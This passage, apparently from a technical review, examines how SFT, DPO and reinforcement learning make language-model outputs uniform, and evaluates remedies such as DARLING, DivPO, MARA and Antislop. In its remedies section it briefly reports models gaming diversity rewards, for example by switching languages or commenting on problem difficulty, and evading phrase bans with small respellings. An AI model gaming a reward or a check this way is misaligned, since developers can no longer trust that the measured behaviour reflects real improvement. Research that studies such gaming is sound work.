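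Karouzos and colleagues created the no-reasoning version of Think to test whether reasoning before answering caused the sameness. They gave the model an empty reasoning section so that it began its answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on the geometry problems, but the answers were generally no more varied. Stories were a partial exception, as their average distance rose by 0.046, about 14% of what post-training had removed.

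The narrowing therefore persists without the reasoning text. But Karouzos and colleagues measured only final answers, not whether the reasoning itself follows templates. The model also had little or no training in answering without reasoning text, and suddenly removing its reasoning may have a different effect from never training it to reason.

### Preferences that a base model already has

Alternatively, the preferred answer may exist before post-training begins. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that SFT mostly reveals preferences from pretraining. They took the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and sampled 50 answers to each from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at every post-training stage. The table gives the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request.

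| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues take these figures to show that convergence is already established after SFT and that later stages add only modestly to it. This seems fair for Olmo, but DPO made more than a modest addition for Tülu, reducing the remaining distance between answers by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198 in the smaller model. If Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline of 0.70 to 0.72 for metaphors with different ideas roughly holds for the other requests, Tülu's answers after SFT were barely more alike than answers with different ideas, and much of the convergence came with DPO. RLVR made little difference in any of the four models.

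The table has no figures for the base models, because a base model needs a special prompt to answer such requests, so it cannot show how much of the similarity SFT introduced. Fortier and colleagues studied that question using metaphors. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that Claude had written. The metaphors taught the pattern "X is a Y" but included neither the five topics the researchers planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) nor the images they expected the model to choose.

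The model still used some images far more often than others. When the researchers retrained all its weights, 57% of its metaphors about time used a river and 79% of those about nostalgia used a photograph. The preference for these images was already in the model, since they cannot have come from the added metaphors, and learning the format was enough to reveal it.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the image the model already preferred, that image usually became more common. Rivers rose from 57% to 90%, although photographs fell from 79% to 75%. When the metaphor was implausible, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake, the model never repeated it in 100 attempts per topic. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one.

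Their own data contradict the second half of this conclusion. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when it appeared five to seven times in the training set, in less than 1% of the examples. Commercial training sets can contain millions of examples, so a phrase that a teacher model produces often could easily appear far more than seven times. Fortier and colleagues reply that models converge on many answers that never appear in the alignment data. This is a reasonable argument that pretraining is one source of the sameness, but it does not rule out others.

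The model never used the implausible metaphors, but after training on them it used its favourite metaphors less, an effect the researchers don't discuss. The share of river metaphors fell from 57% to 39%, and that of photograph metaphors from 79% to 32%. Across the five topics, the favourite image's average share fell from 43% to 26%, and from 39% to 32% when the researchers trained only an adapter. This suggests that unusual examples can weaken a model's habits even when it doesn't copy them, though the experiment doesn't show how much these shares vary between repeated runs.

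### What a prompt can do without any training

Fortier and colleagues also looked for favourite answers in base models. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced a wide range of images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before that opening, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same prompt, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors, respectively. These models had not been through post-training, so writing in the manner of an assistant can by itself make a base model's answers much more alike.

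The prompt could also have the opposite effect. In another test on metaphors about time, the researchers first gave the model three examples. When the examples were well-known comparisons, 99% of the model's metaphors used rivers or thieves. That share fell to 29% when the examples were less conventional, and the remaining metaphors used 26 other images. A base model can evidently answer narrowly or with variety, so it is misleading to describe its diversity as one fixed quantity that training later reduces.

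The Olmo 3 examples also complicate the idea that SFT reveals a preference already present in the base model. The base model mostly compared time to a thief, yet the published examples after SFT, DPO and RLVR all use a river. There is only one example for each model and stage, but if they are typical, post-training did not simply expose the base model's most common comparison. Fortier and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves the model with several competing associations and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

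A modern base model may also have learned from chatbot answers on the web or, in Olmo 3's case, from the instruction data in its base training. In such text, a phrase like "Sure! Happy to help." would tend to accompany a stock answer. Fortier and colleagues mention this possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. Repeating the test on Pythia, an older family of base models whose training text predates ChatGPT, would help show whether the preference comes from human writing or from earlier chatbots.

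Developers also wrap requests to chat models, but usually not to base models, in a template of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Research that Fortier and colleagues cite found that these templates reduce diversity in open-ended writing, even at high sampling temperatures, and that minimal formatting gave the most varied output. When researchers compare a base model without a template to a tuned model with one, they are therefore measuring the effects of both the training and the template.

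### Fiction, where DPO has the larger effect

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in fiction in *Narrative Flattening*. They cut 3,353 human stories short at four points and had four versions of Olmo 32B write five continuations from each point. Most of the stories came from the New Yorker. The rest were from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish, and Tell Me a Story, a collection written from prompts in workshops.

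The researchers measured how the continuations moved between topics, which emotions they expressed and how their style varied. For movement, they calculated the embedding distance between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. This ratio is high when a story stays on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when the distances are all about the same. The table gives the results for New Yorker stories. The last row compares continuations of the same opening, so it measures per-prompt similarity of style.

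| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences of surprise, curiosity or conflict | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance between continuations (base = 1) | n/a | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The base model was much more dramatic than the human writers, and SFT brought it close to their level. DPO then made the continuations much calmer than the originals. DPO also had the largest effect on style, reducing the variance by 55%, compared with 17% for SFT. RLVR changed little and slightly increased the variance. These results differ from Karouzos and colleagues' result for Think, where most of the loss of diversity in meaning came during SFT, but resemble their result for Instruct, where DPO removed a substantial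 share of the diversity that remained.

Li and colleagues also found greater similarity across prompts. The share of sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict differed by 17.8 percentage points between human-written stories from the New Yorker and StoryStar, but by at most 3.3 points between any two sources in the finished model's continuations. The model wrote in much the same emotional register whichever kind of story it was continuing, even though each prompt contained at least 40% of a story.

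To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training, the researchers gave the base model the same written instruction as the tuned models, but without the chat markers. The next table shows how much style varied between stories, with the variance of the human continuations set to 1.

| Source | Base | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
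| Tell Me a Story | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For New Yorker stories, the instruction alone accounts for 88% of the fall from the base model to the final model. Anyone who compared only the base and SFT models would have attributed the change to SFT, though the instruction produces most of it without training. The instruction made almost no difference for the other two sources, and it did not make topic movement more even for any of the three. DPO reduced the variance below the SFT level for all three. Because the tuned models were given the same kind of prompt, this is better evidence of a training effect than any comparison with the base model.

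Some of these changes went in the same direction in other model families. In Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the tuned version wrote fewer sentences of surprise, curiosity or conflict than the base version for all three sources. Changes in style were less consistent, and stylistic variance rose after tuning in Llama's continuations of the two less literary collections. These comparisons include no intermediate models, so they cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning.

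### The claim that alignment plays no part

Mahapatra (2026) goes further than Fortier and colleagues, arguing in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that alignment training is not a cause of the "AI voice". He counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 texts per model. He divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large sample of training text and averaged the 24 ratios, so a score of 8 means that the model used the features at eight times the baseline rate on average. For four base models, he could compare the score with that of an instruction-tuned version.

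| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

Mahapatra's data do not support the conclusion, drawn from the p-values, that alignment has no effect. A p-value of 0.26 means only that the test could not rule out chance, and a noisy test can miss a very large difference. Three of the four averages rose, two of them more than doubling and one increasing almost thirteenfold. If we treat the four models as a sample and average their changes on a logarithmic scale, the tuned versions have about 2.9 times the base versions' average ratio, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 17 times. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate reduction or an enormous increase.

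The increase of 1,194% is not reliable evidence on the other side either, because it depends on an average of ratios that one rare feature can dominate. The tuned OLMo's average ratio was 105, and 87 of that came from headings, which it used at 2,097 times the baseline rate. OLMo's baseline had only about 0.4 headings per million tokens, so even 2,097 times that rate is less than one heading per 1,000 tokens. Headings were about 800 times as common in the Pile, the text collection Mahapatra used as the baseline for most of the other models. Compared with the Pile, the same OLMo texts would have a heading ratio of about 2.6.

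Testing each feature separately and comparing the tuned model with its own base version would be more informative. Juzek and Ward did this with word counts for Llama and found large increases after pretraining. Llama 3.2 3B is also one of the two models Mahapatra uses to isolate the effect of RLHF, although its preference tuning used DPO.

Mahapatra's explanation for the excess is more convincing than his claim about alignment. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the baseline contained all kinds of text. A model could therefore match human writers in each genre and still appear to overuse headings. Mahapatra calls this context shift. He adds that a list or heading makes more of them likely, so one early choice can determine the layout of the rest of the answer. He did not test either mechanism directly.

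Context shift may also help explain why the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the baseline rate. That model had no post-training, so its own RLHF or DPO cannot be the cause. But the phrase occurred only 0.6 times per million tokens in the baseline, and the model may have learned it from chatbot text on the web.

Mahapatra also trained four small Pythia models, each with 410 million parameters, and added a reward for entropy during pretraining, scaled by a coefficient λ. The perplexity column below shows roughly how many equally likely tokens the model was choosing between, so a higher number means worse prediction.

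| λ | Average feature ratio | Perplexity | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra recommends a λ of 5 and argues that only strong regularisation works. But in his results, a λ of 0.1 brought the average ratio closest to 1 and hardly harmed prediction. At a λ of 5, perplexity was sixteen times as high as without regularisation. He interprets this as a sign of greater diversity, but a model that chose words almost at random would also have high perplexity and few repeated sequences. An average near 1 can also hide large errors in opposite directions. If one feature never appears and another appears twice as often as it should, their average ratio is exactly 1. The results therefore do not convincingly show that the model with a λ of 5 is stylistically closer to human text than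 commercial chatbots are. None of the four models had any post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether alignment contributes to the sameness.

### Which explanation fits which habit

Preferences from pretraining are a good explanation for the river and thief metaphors, because base models often produce both when prompted to write a metaphor as an assistant would. They explain "nuanced" less well, since Llama's base model hardly used the word. A prompt or an SFT format can reveal only what a model is already inclined to write, although the model may have picked up that inclination from chatbot text on the web. According to Li and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the lighthouse, again?* (2026) traced recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. If so, one story could combine an image from pretraining with a character's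 name from preference tuning.

A simple contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning understates the evidence that DPO contributes to sameness. DPO's developers derived it from the same objective that RLHF uses, so the earlier argument about small preferences becoming large ones applies to the best policy under either method. In Olmo 3, human and model preferences enter mainly through DPO, and the reinforcement learning that follows mostly rewards correct answers. The small changes in the last column of these tables are therefore evidence about RLVR, and give little indication of what RLHF would have done in its place.

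### Reinforcement learning behind the SFT examples

The models that wrote the SFT examples had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning. Think's teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models whose developers used reinforcement learning extensively. If that training had made the teachers' answers less varied, Think could have become less varied by imitating them, just as other student models pick up their teachers' syntax. The 62-point loss would then appear at SFT in Karouzos and colleagues' table even though reinforcement learning had caused part of it. Instruct's additional examples came partly from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

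Imitation could also narrow a model if its teachers had never been through reinforcement learning, because two teachers represent far less variety than the millions of writers in the pretraining data. An experiment could separate the explanations by fine-tuning copies of one base model on the same prompts with three sets of answers: one written by many different people, one by a model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, and one by that same model after reinforcement learning. If the copy trained on the third set lost more variety than the copy trained on the second, the difference would be an effect of the teacher's reinforcement learning.

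Even that experiment would not explain the sameness of the best-known chatbots. All the evidence in this report that follows a model through separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages comes from Olmo and Tülu, which share a developer and much of their training recipe. Commercial developers may use reinforcement learning for much longer, with rewards for tone and personality as well as correctness, but they do not publish the intermediate models. OpenAI saw creature words become more common during reinforcement learning, under a reward for playful answers that Olmo's recipe does not include.

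## What reduces the sameness, and what it costs

Several stages of training contribute to the sameness, so no single remedy is likely to remove all of it. Developers can change which outputs are rewarded, how the optimiser responds to the reward, or how the finished model generates text. Most published methods target similarity between responses to the same prompt, and would not remove a verbal tic that appears once in every conversation. Methods that suppress particular phrases can reduce such tics but leave the similarity between responses largely unchanged.

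### Taking length and format out of the reward

OpenAI could remove the reward that led its models to mention goblins because that reward had a narrow purpose. The advantage for lists and length usually comes from a general reward model, which developers can't simply switch off. They can instead train the reward model with a separate term for each such feature, much as Arena's style control does for its rankings, and leave those terms out when they score rollouts. Without the list bonus in the earlier example, the share of answers with lists would stay at 1% instead of rising to 86%.

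This correction may go too far, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons also tended to prefer structured answers. It also covers only the features someone has counted, so a policy that no longer gains reward from bold type may still gain it from exclamation marks. Cleaning the preference data isn't enough either. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues saw bold type and lists become more common even when they trained the reward model on cleaned data.

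### Paying for difference among good answers

A reward can also favour answers that differ from the others in their group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their version DARLING. (This is a different team from the one that studied fiction.) A classifier trained on human judgements decides whether two answers to a prompt have the same meaning. The reward for answer y in a group of n is then

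reward(y) = quality(y) × (number of other answers that differ from y) / (n − 1)

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and three of them are the same pun on "bug". The quality scores below are invented, and each joke's advantage is its reward minus the group average.

| Joke | Quality | Advantage from quality alone | Share of the others that differ | DARLING reward | DARLING advantage |
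|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bug" pun, first version | 0.9 | +0.125 | 1/3 | 0.300 | −0.058 |
| "Bug" pun, second version | 0.8 | +0.025 | 1/3 | 0.267 | −0.092 |
| "Bug" pun, third version | 0.8 | +0.025 | 1/3 | 0.267 | −0.092 |
| A different joke | 0.6 | −0.175 | 1 | 0.600 | +0.242 |

Ordinary training would make the different joke rarer, while DARLING makes it more common. But the different joke would gain probability and the best pun would lose some even if the different joke had a quality of only 0.4, so variety can come from worse answers. This is less of a danger in mathematics, where a wrong answer scores zero however unusual it is.

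Li and colleagues multiply the two numbers because adding them would require putting quality and difference on a common scale. Multiplication also has a scale problem when the quality score comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Only the gaps between such scores are meaningful, so adding 1 to all of them doesn't change which answer the model predicts will win. In the example, however, adding 1 to the quality scores would widen the different joke's lead over the best pun in the multiplied score from 0.3 to almost 1.

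The main test used 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o judged the responses for both win rates. The last column comes from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of a model's answers to one prompt differ in meaning.

| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Win rate on creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
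|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding diversity also improves quality. The third row weakens this claim. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise when the scores in a group are close together, and that change alone produced more than half of the improvement on AlpacaEval and almost all of it on creative writing. The gain in variety clearly comes from the diversity reward, which did little harm in these tests. The win rate on hard prompts fell from 33.9% under GRPO to 31.1%, but that difference is small enough to be noise.

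The count of distinct answers somewhat overstates DARLING's improvement. The classifier behind its reward learned from the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so DARLING trains the model on something very close to the test. Both classifiers can also count differences that the user doesn't want. In one published example, the user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and explicitly didn't want the reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each with several lines of justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

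The results in mathematics do not depend on that benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 26.9% of competition problems on the first attempt after training with DARLING, compared with 23.4% after GRPO. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% after DARLING and 53.4% after GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved on both measures. Variety and accuracy rose together in this setting, probably because more varied attempts produced more correct solutions for training to reinforce.

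Li and colleagues also tried a simpler measure of difference, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. In mathematics, the policy learned to raise this score by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and first-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's. In chat, the judges rated this version about as highly as DARLING, but its answers had only 3.59 distinct meanings per prompt. A classifier of meaning is harder to game than a count of word sequences, but the wallet answers suggest that it can be gamed too.

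### Choosing unusual answers as the preferred ones

DPO has no reward during training, so a developer who wants variety has to choose the preference pairs differently. Developers usually sample many answers, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead form a pool of high-scoring answers and a pool of low-scoring ones. They use the most unusual answer in the high pool as the preferred answer and the most typical answer in the low pool as the rejected one. A setting ρ determines how far each pool extends into the range of scores. At 0% the method matches ordinary DPO, and at 50% every answer enters one of the pools.

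In one test of a new method, DivPO, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. More than a tenth of its characters were called Astrid. On average across the three attributes, the number of different values was 24% of the number of valid answers. This fell to 9% after DPO on freshly generated answers and rose to 54% after the equivalent version of DivPO. The abstract's figure of "45.6% more diverse" is a difference in percentage points, and the DivPO result is more than six times the DPO result. Nearly all the answers still had the required format. However, this is an easy case because any valid name is as good as any other.

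The second headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, comes from a task where the model lists five keywords for a story title. The reward score fell by 6.4%. To produce whole stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave the keywords to the original Llama model, which wrote one paragraph from each list.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
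| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At a ρ of 30%, the stories contain 15% more distinct words than DPO's and score 2% lower. At 50%, they contain 30% more and score 7% lower. The trade-off is smooth, so a developer can choose a point on it, but the table's measures of variety and quality are both uncertain. Stories with different words can still have similar plots, and a reward model that favours familiar stories would count some originality as lower quality.

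### Changing the target of training

MARA, the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, needs no measure of difference. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to calculate how much extra reward would make all good answers equally likely. In each batch, the program takes the answers whose reward reaches a threshold and finds the one with the highest probability under the reference model. If that answer is z, the reward of every good answer y becomes

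r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the earlier geometry example, where algebra was fifteen times as common as a diagram, MARA would add 0.27 to the reward for the diagram at a β of 0.1. The best policy would then use the two methods equally often. At a β of 0.001 the addition is only 0.0027, so noise in training could easily hide it.

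In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to output either 1 or 2 at random. All but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single number, usually 1, while many of the MARA runs produced both about equally often. The chat test used the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A reward model not used in training scored MARA's answers higher than those of ordinary methods, but the results on variety were mixed. With a forward KL penalty, MARA produced 4.62 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. With the usual reverse penalty it produced 4.14, a difference from GRPO that is within the margin of error, and the average embedding distance was no better than GRPO's. GX-Chen and colleagues summarise their results as more diversity "with no loss in quality", which fits the number task better than the chat results.

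MARA also has a problem with longer texts, because it equalises individual texts rather than ideas. Suppose two condolence letters pass the threshold, each with an average log-probability of −1 per token, and one is 100 tokens longer. At a β of 0.01, the longer letter gets 1 more unit of reward only because any particular long text is less probable. The method could therefore encourage length or odd wording. It also gives every letter above the threshold the same basic reward, so a better letter no longer gets a higher basic reward than one that barely qualifies.

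Sinha and colleagues instead use inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If all four jokes in the earlier example had earned a reward of 1, each pun would receive 1.33 and the different joke 4. DARLING would give them 1/3 and 1, which is the same ratio. The two methods always produce the same ratio when a group contains only two kinds of equally good answer. With inverse probability scaling, the policy should end up giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

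Training a model to give answers in proportion to their reward suits tasks where answers are either right or wrong, because the right ones become equally likely and the wrong ones disappear. It is less attractive when rewards are graded. If one answer earns 1 and ten mediocre ones earn 0.2 each, the model would give the best answer only a third of the time.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions. It raised the share of solutions the model found from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing block structures, and from 10% to 61% in Boolean logic. The 44% was the best result from fifteen combinations of settings. With groups of four, the share was only 18%, and increasing the group size from 16 to 32 lowered it in two of the three settings tried (from 41% to 32% and from 44% to 26%). Nobody has shown that the method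 works on prose, where almost every text is a separate outcome. If four letters all differ in some word, each has a frequency of one in four, and dividing by that frequency does not change their ranking. A developer would first need a classifier to group the letters by meaning or layout.

Outcomes can vary while the routes to them stay uniform. In a grid experiment with two equally good destinations, the method kept both in use, but the policy took only a few of the possible paths to each. A reasoning model could similarly reach varied conclusions through one template.

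### Entropy terms, other penalties and wider clipping

Another approach keeps the rewards and changes the penalty. The KL penalty combines two costs. One is for writing text that is improbable under the reference model, and the other is for having low entropy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to separate them. If the first has weight β and the second has weight η, the best policy is

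π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) × exp(r(y)/η)

With η twice as large as β, the fifteen-to-one preference for algebra shrinks to about four to one. Typicality bias raises the exponent on π_ref above 1, and increasing η relative to β lowers it again. But the lower exponent affects bad text as much as good text. An answer that was a million times less likely than a normal one becomes only a thousand times less likely, unless its reward is lower. A larger η also reduces the effect of rewards. Adding an entropy bonus to an ordinary KL penalty has the same effect in this calculation. Wang and colleagues argue that in reasoning models the bonus may also weaken the link between the reasoning and the problem.

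*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested several alternatives to the reverse KL penalty normally used in DPO. The reverse KL penalty typically matched preferences best but gave less varied answers. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that the type of penalty may not be the only cause of such a result, since its strength also matters.

Clipping limits how fast rare tokens can recover. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance published in 2025, raises the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A rewarded token that starts at 1% and gains the maximum from every batch then passes 50% after 16 batches, compared with 22 under the old limit. The change takes almost no work to implement. However, a token that earns a high reward by luck can also rise faster, and a solution that never appears among the rollouts still gains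 nothing. DAPO was tested on mathematics, so its results are weak evidence about whether wider clipping would preserve a range of prose styles.

### Asking the finished model for variety

Raising the temperature requires no training but makes every token less predictable, even where only one continuation makes sense. Lanchantin and colleagues found that higher temperatures did not fix the repetitive personas, because quality dropped sharply. Raising the temperature works better on a model that has kept its variety. At temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, Li and colleagues' DARLING models offered better combinations of quality and variety than models trained with GRPO.

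Verbalised sampling reduces sameness by changing the prompt. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The method works around the model's preference for the most typical answer, because a typical list of five jokes has to contain different jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed the method alongside their account of typicality bias.

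The probabilities in verbalised sampling may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalised sampling with a plain request for many answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage of the possibilities was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with verbalised sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2% and raised Llama's to 93.8%. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the model see its earlier answers as it writes the next one. These questions are closer to listing countries than to writing jokes, so the probabilities might be more useful on other tasks. Generating five essays takes about five times as long as generating one, and all five may still open with the same phrase.

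Newer methods train the model to vary on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to link different kinds of answer to special mode tokens in the prompt. *PRISM* (2026) also gives the model a control for sampling different correct answers, and reports that using it during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code kept the rollouts varied. Such a control could suit users who want consistency, because the setting can stay the same until someone asks for an alternative.

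### Suppressing overused phrases

A list of banned phrases is the most direct remedy for tics that recur across prompts. Blocking tokens is crude, however, and can remove words that aren't on the list. If a tokeniser splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and samples again. The setting s runs from 0, which permits the phrase, to 1, which practically forbids it.

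At an s of 0.1, the program divides the word's probability by ten, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. If "tapestry" had a 30% chance of coming next in a story, its chance would fall to about 4%. In an essay about tapestries, where its chance might be 99.9%, it would fall only to about 99%. An intermediate setting can thus make the word rare where it is a mannerism and keep it where the request calls for it.

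Paech and colleagues built the lists by comparing 2,000 stories from each model with human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people did, though the ratio is inflated because the name is so rare. The next table shows what happened when they suppressed between 2,000 and 8,000 patterns in that model. GPT-5 rated the writing out of 100.

| Method | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality | Other cost |
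|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking during generation | 100% | Slightly above the original | 69% to 96% lower speed |
| FTPO, a fine-tuning method | 83% to 92% | Within 1% of the original | Small losses in mathematics and general knowledge |
| DPO on the same examples | 80% to 82% | 6 to 15 points lower | Less varied vocabulary |
| Banning first tokens | not given here | As low as 28 with 8,000 patterns | Repetition and incoherence |

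Backtracking makes generation 3 to 25 times slower, so Paech and colleagues also used its corrections as training data. Each example stops just before the unwanted phrase. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the preferred ones include "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The training method, FTPO, raises the preferred tokens until they lead by a set margin, then stops, and penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary. DPO promotes only one alternative at a time and has no such stopping point, which probably explains some of the damage it does to the writing.

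Suppression rates count only the listed patterns, and a model can replace a banned phrase with a close relative. Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models evaded bans by slightly changing the spelling or using related word forms. "Voice barely above a whisper" could become "voice hardly louder than a whisper", which a list would miss even though a reader would notice it. Banning a name can similarly make another name more common. If Elara has a 50% chance and the next most likely name 20%, removing Elara raises the second name to 40%. After FTPO, a combined measure of lexical diversity stayed between 95% and 102% of its original value, so the model had lost thousands of stock phrases without using a noticeably wider vocabulary. Building a new list from the retrained model's output would show whether other phrases had taken their place.

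Paech and colleagues consider written instructions a weak alternative, because listing forbidden words can make a model more likely to use them. However, Boggia's one-line instruction against emphatic contrasts made them much rarer in speeches and arguments. It may have worked because a model can avoid one construction more easily than thousands of listed words.

### Whether context can still change the default

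Instructions can reduce sameness only if the model can still follow them after post-training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with values instead of writing style. Their multiple-choice questions were about everyday decisions, and each option expressed one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then told the models which side to answer from.

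The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, including those on subjects the training didn't cover. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. When the models wrote answers in their own words, they could still take the other side for longer, but this ability eventually declined too.

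Refusal explains only a small part of the failure. The models had mostly stopped recognising which option matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama models only on questions about which option expresses which value. Recognition and instruction-following both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The researchers acknowledge that the recovery may partly reflect the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. Still, it suggests that a model can have a narrow default without losing the alternatives.

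It is uncertain how far this applies to style. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models learn from many kinds of request. Boggia found that deployed models can still drop a construction when asked, but the long story openings that Li, Zhu and colleagues supplied did little to vary the emotional register of Olmo's fiction. Researchers could run an equivalent test for style by training a model to favour bulleted answers and measuring, at each checkpoint, how often it could still write a plain paragraph on request.

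Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop the default from narrowing. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, a language model classifies the answers, and training penalises departures from the target. In theory, this changes only how often each perspective appears and leaves the best answers within it unchanged. If ordinary RLHF would produce 95% of answers from one perspective and 5% from another, a target of 50% each, weighted equally with the RLHF result, would produce about 81% and 19%. The practical version has so far been tested in two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It moved the mix towards the target, and the model still learned the rewarded behaviour.

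This version measures the mix across many prompts, so the model can still give the same answer when someone repeats a question. A person who asks twice about a drug dose should get the same answer, and a company that builds on a model needs its output format to stay fixed. Methods such as DARLING and MARA reward variety on every prompt they train on, so to keep answers consistent in these cases, a developer would have to restrict the methods to prompts with several good answers.

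### What developers have adopted

Developers have disclosed mainly simple measures, such as OpenAI's removal of the goblin reward. Olmo 3's published recipe includes wider clipping, adopted for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rather than to improve prose. Arena's style control reduces the incentive to use formatting to win votes but does not itself change any model.

Researchers at Meta developed DARLING and DivPO, but neither paper reports using its method in a Meta product. People who run their own models can already suppress phrases, because Antislop is free to use and ExLlama, a program for running open models, has a stricter string ban. Users of commercial chatbots mostly have to rely on prompts. Clark and colleagues' comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 cannot show whether Anthropic made the newer model's wording easier on purpose or which method it used.
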